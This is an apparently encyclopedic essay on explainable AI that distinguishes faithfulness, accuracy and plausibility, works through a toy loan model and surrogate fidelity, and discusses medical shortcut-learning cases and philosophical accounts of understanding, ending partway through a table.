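# Truth, understanding and interpretability as values in explainable AI

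## What do truth, understanding, interpretability and accuracy mean for an AI explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. For example, a bank that refuses a loan because of a computer's score may have to give the applicant a reason, and doctors using a program that flags tumours on scans will want to know what in the image set it off. Some XAI researchers design systems simple enough to follow directly, while others leave a complicated system as it is and produce an explanation of it afterwards. Philosophers of science, who have long studied explanation and understanding, have joined them, and much of the resulting debate is about what a good explanation has to be.

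AI systems became harder to explain when they began to learn from data. Many early programs followed rules that people had written by hand. MYCIN, a research system of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could show a doctor which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Neural networks have no hand-written rules to show, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from them. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, attribute the present difficulty to the large "deep" networks that came later. Their count of publications shows that interest in explanation techniques spread through the research community only from 2017. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, had started a programme named Explainable AI in 2016. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*,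 credit the programme with making after-the-fact explanation mainstream, while designing systems that need no separate explanation became secondary.

### Why the makers of a model may not know how it works

Here, a model is a function that takes in facts and returns an output. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes how developers obtain one by supervised learning, the most familiar method. They collect examples that pair an input with a known answer, such as the details of past borrowers and whether each repaid. They choose a general form for the function, with many adjustable numbers called parameters. An optimisation procedure then changes the parameters step by step to shrink the gap between the function's outputs and the recorded answers, so nobody ever writes down a rule for who should get a loan. Finally, the developers test the function on examples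 they had held back.

Some models are simple enough that a person can read the rule they follow. A linear model with four inputs multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products, so anyone can see which input counted most. A deep neural network consists of a vast number of small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them, and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. The arithmetic is simple, and a developer can print out any weight. But there may be hundreds of billions of connections, and a weight of 0.37 on one of them has no label. It affects the output only in combination with the others, and nothing in ordinary training pushes the parts of the network to correspond to ideas people already have.

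In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes that outsiders are often alarmed to learn how little the makers of AI systems understand them. He borrows a colleague's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built", meaning that developers set the conditions, but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. He also reports progress in identifying some parts of that structure. A full printout of a model's numbers would not help much. Räz points out that one could answer "why this output?" by citing the model, all the training data and every step of the training, but that this would not be an explanation because nobody could take it in.

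A model can be opaque because of its complexity, but also because of secrecy or a reader's lack of expertise. A company may keep its model secret, as with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Even a model that is open to inspection is opaque to anyone without the training to read it, which will include most of the people it is used to assess. Publishing the model ends secrecy, and a plain-language guide or an expert adviser can make up for missing expertise, but none of these helps when the function is too large for anyone to grasp.

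A model that people cannot follow, whatever the reason, is usually called a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term to functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that are proprietary. Afroogh and colleagues define the term relative to the observer, so the same model can be a glass box to its developers and a black box to a physician.

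### Three relations that the word "true" runs together

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant, and the bank explains that the refusal was because of a past default. Asking whether this explanation is true can mean asking about any of three different pairs of things.

The bank built the model to predict who will repay, and the model's accuracy is how often its outputs match what borrowers go on to do. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it correctly represents what made the model produce its output. The bank's sentence is faithful if the record of a past default played the part in this refusal that the sentence gives it. A listener may also take the sentence to make a claim about the world, that people who have defaulted once are likely to default again. Whether that is true doesn't depend on the model.

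Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call the first two relations "predictive accuracy" and "descriptive accuracy" (faithfulness). They pair them because someone using a model to learn about the world can be misled by errors in how the model approximates the data and in how the interpretation approximates the model. If the model fits the data badly, even a perfectly faithful interpretation will reproduce the model's mistakes.

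An explanation can be faithful to a model that predicts well and still be false about the world. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a linear model that predicts who will catch flu. The weight on "has been vaccinated" may be positive or negative, depending on whether the developers also included indicators of old age, infancy and weak immunity. If they left those out, and frail people get vaccinated more often, vaccination can raise the predicted risk. The explanation "The model rated this patient's risk higher because she was vaccinated" would then be faithful to the model, which might predict quite well, but false as a statement about what vaccines do to people.

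Rudin notes that in XAI, "explanation" means an account of how a model works, not how the world works. Räz makes the same distinction between understanding a model and understanding something with a model. He also observes that both kinds of understanding can fall short of factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true. An approximate explanation misrepresents the model, and a simpler model that predicts less well captures less of the phenomenon it was built for.

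Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to the person who receives it, and it is distinct from all three relations. "Refused because of a past default" would convince almost any loan officer, whether or not the model used data on past defaults.

### A model small enough to check

It is hard to know whether an explanation of a real black box is faithful, because nobody can read the facts needed to check it. A toy model with a known rule avoids this problem. The one used here has three yes-or-no inputs, and its only rule is to approve the loan if income is high AND (there is no past default OR there is a guarantor).

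| Income | Past default | Guarantor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | Yes | Approve |
| High | No | No | Approve |
| High | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| High | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Low | Yes or no | Yes or no | Refuse |

The last row stands for four combinations, so there are eight in all, and three of them lead to approval. The model's whole working is visible, so anyone can test an explanation of it against the rule. An applicant with a high income, a past default and no guarantor is refused. The explanation "because of the past default" is faithful, since the applicant would have been approved without the default, but incomplete, since a guarantor would also have led to approval. An applicant with a low income, a past default and a guarantor is also refused. The bank could send this applicant an identical letter, and it would be equally plausible, but the explanation would be false,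 because the guarantor already makes up for the default and the low income alone produces the refusal.

The toy model's accuracy is a separate question, because the rule contains no information about whether people with high incomes and guarantors actually repay.

### Good scores and different reasons

The most common way to explain a black box is to build a simpler model that imitates it, called a surrogate model, and derive the explanation from the surrogate. Its builders usually report its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the black box. High fidelity does not imply that the surrogate is accurate or that it works the way the black box does.

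Suppose a black-box model predicts whether each of 1,000 loan applicants will repay. The bank knows which of them later did, and the model is right about 900. A surrogate model gives the same answer as the black box in 850 cases, so its fidelity is 85 per cent. How often is the surrogate right?

The two models disagree on 150 cases. The answers are yes or no, so in each of those cases exactly one of them is right. Call *k* the number of disagreements that fall among the black box's 100 errors. In those *k* cases the surrogate is right where the black box was wrong. In the other 150 − *k* it is wrong where the black box was right. The surrogate's total is therefore

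900 − (150 − *k*) + *k* = 750 + 2*k*.

Since *k* can be anything from 0 to 100, the surrogate may be right on as few as 750 cases or as many as 950. At *k* = 100, it is more accurate than the black box it was built to imitate, because it corrects all 100 of the black box's errors and makes only 50 new ones. At *k* = 75, both models are right on 900 cases but still disagree about 150 people.

So accuracy and fidelity together determine the surrogate's own accuracy only to within a range of 200 cases, and none of the numbers in the example measures faithfulness. For instance, "approve if income is high" gives the same output as the toy model for seven of the eight possible combinations of inputs, and so does "approve if income is high and there is no past default". Their scores are equal, although only the second uses the default record. Fidelity also depends on who applies. If every applicant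 in the bank's files with a high income and a past default had a guarantor, the income rule would match the toy model on all the files. It would have perfect fidelity while leaving out two of the three inputs the model uses, and the gap would show only when someone with a high income, a past default and no guarantor applied.

Rudin gives a higher-stakes example, models that predict re-arrest. Most of them use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, but do not use race itself. A surrogate could therefore reproduce much of such a model's behaviour with a rule that a person will be arrested because he is black. The rule would summarise the outputs fairly well but be false about the computation. She thinks something like this went wrong when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model containing race to the outputs of COMPAS and concluded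 that COMPAS itself depended on race. COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history, but outsiders could not check this directly because the formula is secret.

She also argues that if a surrogate agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user who cannot tell which tenth cannot trust any of them. This is too harsh, because anyone who can run both models on a case can see whether their outputs match. The 150 disagreements in the loan example are therefore easy to find and set aside. But the argument is also too lenient, since the reasons may differ even in the 850 cases where the outputs match. Researchers have had to devise separate tests of faithfulness to check whether they do.

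### Understanding, interpretability and a loose vocabulary

An explanation can be faithful without giving readers the understanding they want. To understand something is to grasp how or why it works well enough to use the information. Someone who understands the toy model can say what would happen if a refused applicant found a guarantor, even without having seen that case before, whereas someone who has only memorised a list of past decisions cannot. Philosophers disagree about what else understanding requires, and about whether a partly false explanation can provide it. According to Räz, an explanation must be grounded in the facts and take a form that people can grasp, but these requirements are in tension because making something graspable usually means leaving things out or deliberately distorting them.

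Interpretability is a property of the model. A model is interpretable if a given person can understand it to a sufficient degree, so interpretability depends on who the person is and how much understanding is required. Lipton examines a strict version on which a person must be able to work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. The toy model easily meets this standard. But he notes that a rule list can be so unwieldy, or a decision tree so deep, that a compact neural network is easier to follow. Interpretability therefore depends on a model's size as well as its type, and researchers who call short rule lists and small trees inherently interpretable are relying on those models being short or small.

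Audience matters too. Murdoch and colleagues imagine a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician who all consult the same model of genetic data. Each may need a different interpretation, and all four can be consistent with one another. A listener's needs can determine which facts to include in an explanation, but they can't change the facts themselves.

When a model is not interpretable, people get a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for the finished model without changing it. Post hoc methods include surrogates and feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to an output, for example one number for income and another for the default. Language models can also give self-explanations, their own accounts in words of how they reached an answer. Many post hoc methods are local, meaning that they describe the model only for cases close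 to a particular one. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), such an approximation is accurate only for a particular slice of the model, and a user is not justified in applying it to a different sort of applicant. Lipton's comparison with human explanation counts as much for post hoc explanation as against it. When people explain their own decisions, they do not describe the workings of their brains either, and listeners often find what they say useful.

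Faithfulness, accuracy and understanding are epistemic values, meaning they are worth having for the sake of knowing or understanding. Fairness, profit and safety are non-epistemic values. An explanation may serve them, but whether it does is a separate question from whether it is true or anyone has understood it.

Researchers do not use these words consistently. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) makes the common complaint that the field has no widely accepted nomenclature. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues object that writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. They propose to keep "interpretability" for a passive property of a model and "explainability" for anything done to make its functioning clear. Rudin distinguishes the words more sharply, using "explainable" for a black box that has a second model attached and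 "interpretable" for a model that needs none. Räz treats all of XAI as part of interpretability. Afroogh and colleagues, writing in 2026, still found the usage unsettled and offered only provisional definitions for their own paper.

"Transparent" is probably the most ambiguous of these terms. Some authors use it to mean that a system is not opaque, others that it is inherently interpretable, and others that its code is public. A company could meet a demand for transparency in the last sense by publishing all hundred billion weights of a network, without telling a refused applicant anything more about why she was refused.

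## If a system is accurate, why ask how it reaches its conclusions?

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large medical project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

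The researchers scored each model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the neural network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

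Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that asthmatic patients were less likely to die was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers never saw the asthma rule inside the neural network, but they inferred that a more accurate model trained on the same kind of records must have learned the same pattern. They knew how to repair the network for asthma, for example by retraining it without that input, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead.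 It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model adds up the effects of each input, shown as a readable curve, and of a few pairs of inputs, shown as charts. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The earlier worry about other hidden patterns was therefore reasonable, although these results do not show which patterns the old network contained.

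For some purposes, the asthma pattern needs no correction. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the uncorrected model a good one for health insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the care they usually get. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care. Few asthmatic patients in the records went without it, so a test on those records can't measure that outcome. Correcting the weight on asthma would probably lower the model's test score.

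### Models that recognised the hospital

Further testing did reveal failures in other models. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from the first two. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but even the top of its plausible range (0.745 to 0.885) is well below 0.931.

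The likely cause was a difference between the hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images, so a program that recognised the hospital and ignored the lungs would still do well. Its score can be estimated from these rates. In the test set, about 92 per cent of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of those without it came from the NIH. Suppose the program rates every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and makes no other distinction. Now draw one image with pneumonia and one without:

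- The first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH in 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.736 of draws, and the program ranks them correctly.
- The reverse happens in 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.016 of draws, and the program ranks them wrongly.
- Both come from the same hospital in the remaining 0.248, which count as coin tosses.

The AUC is therefore about 0.736 + 0.248/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this test and measured 0.861.

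A neural network trained to recognise the hospital identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the images come from the same one, and the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone.

To check that the uneven rates were responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled several groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, a network trained on the group scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Making the hospital a better predictor of pneumonia had raised the score on images from the two hospitals without improving the network's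 performance in Indiana.

The same thing happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) describes X-ray models that lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), researchers removed the giveaways they knew about, such as age differences between patient groups, and cropped the images to the lungs, but their models still used signs of where an image came from to tell COVID-19 from pneumonia.

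### What a test score is evidence for

Developers hold back test examples to catch a model that has memorised its training data. This does not catch a model that relies on a pattern found throughout the dataset, because the held-back examples contain the pattern too. Test accuracy is therefore evidence about cases that arise in the same way as the test cases. The income-only rule for loans had the same weakness, because it could match every decision in the bank's files and still be wrong about a new kind of applicant.

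The main argument for wanting a model's reasons as well as accuracy is that knowing them lets people predict failures. Someone who knows what a model relies on can ask whether that will still be present in the next hospital or next year.

Testing a system in more places is a partial substitute for asking how it reaches its conclusions. It would have exposed the flaw in the X-ray models. But the asthma rule would pass at any hospital that sends asthmatics to intensive care, and would fail only once doctors acted on it. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network could learn to detect the tube and do well at many hospitals, then miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who most need a diagnosis.

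### Do explanations expose the fault?

The argument assumes that people who receive an explanation will notice what is wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested this with a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

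They then showed 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the two errors were on photographs of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked. The students then answered the same questions after seeing the same photographs with the regions that mattered most according to LIME, a method that explains individual predictions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

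This is a large change, but the experiment was an easy test. It had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The questions invited the students to look for a flaw, and 17 of them distrusted the classifier before seeing any explanation. Anyone can also recognise that snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf.

A second experiment in the same paper is closer to a real choice. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sorted online posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. The posts contained clues, such as authors' names, that would be useless elsewhere. The first classifier was right on 94.0 per cent of held-back posts but only 57.3 per cent of web pages about the same subjects. The second, trained after they had removed many of those clues from its data, was right on 88.6 per cent of posts and 69.0 per cent of web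 pages. Anyone choosing by test accuracy on the posts would have picked the worse one. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better one after seeing a few of the words behind each classifier's predictions, so the explanations partly made up for missing test data. By contrast, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, participants in an earlier study of the same posts looked at many of a classifier's mistakes without noticing the problem.

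Explanations were less useful for the X-ray models. Zech and colleagues had already found the failure by testing in Indiana when they used heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence an output, to see how a network recognised the hospital. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But the network did not need the token, because in a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent confidence. A doctor looking at such a map would find nothing as obvious as snow. The researchers had to look through the images themselves to discover that one department stored its scans with the colours inverted.

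Even when a model is fully readable, spotting its errors depends on what its readers know. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge. Caruana and colleagues' later model also shows a jump in risk at about age 86, but they can't tell whether it arises because doctors treat patients over 85 differently or is an artefact. They warn that their curves show correlations and would change if they added or removed inputs. Explanations have caught failures that ordinary testing missed, mainly when people could name what the model relied on and already knew it was wrong.

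### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Defenders of opaque systems reply that doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. Demanding an explanation first would have denied patients effective treatment.

Relying on plausible explanations has also harmed patients. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because their theory of the disease implied that this would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these participants were developing more cancers, and dying more often, than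 those who did not receive the supplements. In both cases, measuring results was a better guide than relying on a plausible mechanism. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too, and is tested less consistently than a computer's. If a black box finds more tumours than the alternatives, rejecting it because nobody can explain it will leave some patients undiagnosed.

On this view, the model in the asthma case correctly predicted what would happen to patients under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use that prediction for a different decision. The remedy is to test a model on the decision it is supposed to inform.

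I think this is right, but it requires much more than accuracy. In a drug trial, researchers give the treatment to some patients and not others, then compare what happens. A held-back test set contains only patients whose doctors never saw the model's advice, so in this respect a model with an excellent test score is like a drug that nobody has taken yet. The aspirin example supports using opaque models that have done well in trials of their actual use. Even then, a trial of the pneumonia network might have revealed the asthma problem only by harming the asthmatics it sent home, whereas the readable rule revealed it beforehand.

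### Reliability without transparency

Some philosophers have turned this appeal to results into a theory of justified belief called reliabilism. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. People are justified in believing what they see, for instance, without knowing any optics. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this theory to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check, and call the result computational reliabilism. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, tests of whether its results survive changes in the assumptions, its record of success and failure, and expert knowledge. Durán later extended the theory to algorithms in general.

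In a passage about medical AI that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes, Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency may help to build trust but does not give sufficient reason to believe that a black box is reliable. This seems correct, because a person can follow every step of a bad rule, and someone still has to establish that the method used to explain a black box is reliable.

But a process is reliable only over some range of conditions. The X-ray network was reliable at ranking a mixture of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and less reliable on images from Indiana. A high score on the mixture does not show where the range ends. Researchers can find out by testing the model on cases from the new setting, without knowing how it reaches its conclusions. Zech and colleagues recommend doing this with data from a varied collection of hospitals.

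But nobody can collect cases from next year, or from a policy that no hospital has tried. To claim that a model will be reliable in those conditions, people have to assume that whatever it depends on will stay the same, which is hard to judge without some idea of what it depends on. Computational reliabilism allows for such knowledge, which can come from experts and, in part, from tests with altered inputs. It doesn't require that anyone be able to follow the model's internal steps. Average reliability also doesn't show how serious the rare errors are. A face-recognition system that almost always identifies the right suspect may still lead to an innocent person being imprisoned.

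### Checking or justifying instead of explaining

Two papers from 2026 propose replacements for after-the-fact (post hoc) explanation. In one, Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real-world outcomes, under certification protocols set by scientific communities. They distinguish trust, a psychological confidence in a system, from reliance, which can be based on consistent performance without any understanding of the mechanism. They criticize post hoc explanation for users but do not object to inherently interpretable models, and they still see a role for technical study of a model's internals.

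Checking a system's outputs works best when the correct answer is known soon afterwards and does not depend on the system's advice, as when a biopsy confirms or refutes a reading of a scan. Predictions of death from pneumonia are harder to check, because doctors who admit a patient change the outcome. An expert might still have caught the asthma error by comparing the outputs with medical knowledge, but only if they had thought to look at asthmatic patients as a group.

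Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people affected by a decision are owed a justification for it, which is different from an account of its causes. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. A man who gives blood only to get a free test for an infection has a motivating reason but no good normative reason, because he could see his doctor without putting anyone at risk. An appeals judge relies on the same distinction when assessing the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without investigating what drove the decision.

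They argue that a patient low in the queue for a kidney should hear why the distribution of benefits and harms is acceptable, for example in terms of need and the chance of a successful transplant. A list of the inputs that influenced the algorithm's output would not explain this. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without readily understanding it, as they do with paracetamol. They still favour simple models where feasible.

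The proposal identifies something that explanations leave out, since a faithful account of an unfair rule does not make the rule fair. But it takes reliability as given, so the problem of new conditions remains. Two of the paper's examples also suggest that justification sometimes needs an explanation. One is an organ-allocation algorithm that is simple and fair except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Babic and colleagues use it to show that understanding does not guarantee trust, and they grant in a footnote that understanding can be a reason for distrust. Giving people a reason for distrust is a considerable benefit here, because an audit of outcomes would find the flaw only if the auditors happened to record what cars the patients drove.

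In the other example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. Babic and colleagues say that this may be defensible if the white patients really are sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital's measure of sickness misses more of the Black patients who are ill. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, so judging whether the policy is justified requires knowing how the hospital identifies the sick.

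## What does it take to understand an AI system?

A refused loan applicant wants to understand the decision, while an auditor may want to understand the model behind it. Philosophers call the first understanding-why, which concerns a single fact, and the second objectual understanding, which concerns a whole system of interdependent parts, such as the bank's model or the climate. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) also considers functional understanding, an idea from psychology, which covers a thing's purpose and behaviour but not its mechanism. Someone who knows that an alarm clock beeps because its owner set it to wake her, but not that a circuit has closed, has a functional understanding of the clock. A functional understanding of an AI model covers what the model is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs.

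The toy loan model approves an application if income is high and there is either no past default or a guarantor. Suppose Ana has a high income, a past default and no guarantor, so the model refuses her. She understands why if she grasps that the default counted against her and that a guarantor would have made up for it. She can then say how to get the loan next time, but not whether a guarantor would help her brother, whose income is low.

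A loan officer who has worked with the model for years may understand it functionally. He knows that it is meant to pick out people who will repay, and that most approvals go to people with high incomes and clean records. He can guess the usual outcomes but not the unusual ones, such as what happens to someone with a low income and a guarantor. If he memorised the outputs for all eight combinations of inputs, he could predict every decision, but he still would not know how the model reaches them. If the records of past defaults went offline, for example, he could not tell whether the model could still process low-income applicants, because that depends on whether the program checks income first and stops there. An auditor who has read the program could tell, because she has an objectual understanding of the model.

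Páez thinks people who settle for functional understanding have given up on explaining why a model does what it does and are treating it like an oracle. He concedes that this is good enough for film recommendations. But when a model causes unexpected harm, its past record does not help a court decide who was at fault.

### Does understanding one decision require the whole model?

Páez considers a man who has often heard on the news that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but has never thought about how. The man knows why the planet is warming, Páez says, but does not understand why. He cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. To answer such questions, he would need some grasp of how the atmosphere works. Following the philosopher Stephen Grimm, Páez concludes that understanding-why is a local form of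 objectual understanding, so nobody can understand a model's decision without some grasp of the model.

Ana does need more than the words "past default". She has to know how the model treats people with high incomes, but not how it treats everyone else. The argument therefore supports only the claim that an explanation of one decision has to describe how the model treats similar cases. Páez makes the stronger claim that understanding individual decisions requires a simplified model of the whole black box.

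An example in *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) suggests that this is too strong. They imagine a neural network that has learned to output the absolute value of any number, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. For positive numbers, the output is the same as the input. Someone who knows only this can explain why 3 gave 3 and correctly predict what 4 will give. She will go wrong if she applies the same rule to −4, so she also needs to know where the rule stops holding. That is a fact about the wider model, but knowing it takes much less than understanding the whole model.

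### What can people learn by changing the inputs?

Many explanation methods let people change an input and see how the output changes. Páez objects that this tinkering produces only generalizations "with a very weak inductive base". In his view, true counterfactual reasoning, about what would have happened if things had been different, is purely theoretical and requires knowledge of how the model works.

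Ana can experiment with the toy model by resubmitting her original application three times, changing one input each time. She is approved when she has a clean record and also when she has a guarantor. She is refused when she has a low income, as she was originally. She might conclude that the model ignores income, and the rule "approve anyone who has a clean record or a guarantor" fits all four results. But four of the eight combinations of inputs are untested, and each could lead to approval or refusal, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit what she has seen.

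So far this supports Páez. But Ana could learn every output of the model by trying the other four combinations. That is impossible with a large model, since 30 yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations and changing them one at a time tests only 31. Even with a large model, though, a little general knowledge makes each trial much more informative. Suppose the bank tells Ana that a higher income, a clean record or a guarantor never counts against anyone. Only five of the sixteen rules are then possible. She tries one more application, with a low income, a clean record and a guarantor, and the model refuses it. Since this is the best possible low-income application, the model must refuse all the others too, which leaves only the true rule.

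Scientists also learn about causes by experiment. In the same paper, Páez calls manipulation an obvious source of causal knowledge and the ability to bring a system into new states a sign of understanding. An AI model is unusually easy to experiment on, because anyone with access can set each input exactly, hold the others fixed and repeat the trial. His criticism is right about people who generalize from a few haphazard trials to many untested cases, but wrong about the tested cases themselves. Ana can know without a theory that a guarantor would have got her the loan, because she has seen the result.

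The surrogate models that Páez prefers have a similar weakness. A surrogate can be a short decision tree, and a reader can follow its other branches to see what would have happened to a different applicant. But its builders usually fit it to the black box's outputs on a sample of inputs, so they have the same kind of evidence as Ana. Although they normally have far more of it and turn it into an explicit rule that further trials can refute, they still don't have independent knowledge of how the black box works.

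In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez raises further objections to methods that report which small change would have reversed a decision. What counts as a small change depends on how the method measures the distance between two applications, and there is no principled way to choose that measure. Many of these methods also change one input while holding the rest fixed, although in real life they change together. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job will have spent less time with her employer, which a model may count against her. This is a good reason not to treat the output as advice, but a weaker reason to conclude that the method cannot help people understand the model, since the model will process any combination of inputs, however unlikely.

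### Understanding as an ability

One philosophical account of explainable AI, which draws on the work of Angela Potochnik, Alison Hills and Catherine Elgin, holds that a person understands why something is so if she grasps an explanation of it. The explanation consists of information about causal patterns relevant to why it is so. To grasp it, she must accept the explanation and be able to use the information.

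A causal pattern here means that changing one thing, without interfering with anything else that affects the result, would change something else in a regular way across a range of circumstances. The pattern can have exceptions and a limited scope. One causal pattern in the toy model is that applicants with a high income and a past default get the loan if they add a guarantor. Ana grasps this if she is willing to reason from it and can work out what she, or someone in her position, should do. The account leaves open that people may understand things in other ways, but just feeling that one understands does not count.

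The account then uses understanding to define three other terms, each relative to a stakeholder, meaning anyone who builds, uses or is affected by the system. A model is interpretable, as before, if that person can understand it well enough, and "transparent" means the same. A model is explainable to a stakeholder if and only if it comes with a method whose output explains the system's decision in a way that puts that person in a position to understand it. The model is therefore still explainable to an applicant who throws away the bank's letter unread, because the letter only had to put her in a position to understand.

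The phrase "to a sufficient degree" reflects that understanding comes in degrees. A climate scientist understands better than a layperson why wildfires have become more frequent, but a layperson who has learned about higher temperatures and drought understands it to some extent. The account sets no threshold, and setting one would be hard without saying what the person needs the understanding for.

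A developer has to find and repair faults, so she must be able to predict the effect of changing the training data or part of the model. A doctor has to decide whether to follow a model's advice about a particular patient, so he must know which kinds of patient it handles badly. A refused applicant needs to be able to spot a mistake in her record, contest the decision or get a different one next time. These abilities cannot be ranked on a single scale, because the developer knows far more about the model than the doctor does but, without medical training, might fail to see that its advice makes no sense for a particular patient.

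Páez notes that people expect science students to become experts eventually but don't expect doctors or parole officers to become computer scientists. An explanation that helps developers may therefore never help these users, and he thinks many AI researchers build explanations for people like themselves. A model's inner workings may still matter to non-experts. Räz distinguishes what an explanation is about from the information it uses. An applicant asks about an output, but a good answer may have to mention how the developers trained the model if, for example, their records contained few people like her.

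### Is a list of weights an explanation?

Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks of any size are already explainable, and that AI doesn't require a special theory of explanation. They apply four standard accounts of scientific explanation to a network that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers, and in a clinic it agreed with experts on 90 per cent of images.

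| Account | What explains an event | Applied to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Laws and particular facts from which the event follows logically | All the weights and connections, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that an image goes into the most probable grade |
| Inductive-statistical | Statistical laws and particular facts that make the event probable | The training procedure and training data, which make accurate grading probable |
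| Causal-mechanical | The causal processes and interactions that led to the event | The operations of each layer on the image and the signals between the nodes |
| New mechanist | Parts and activities that regularly produce the event | The nodes and layers that turn an image into a grade |

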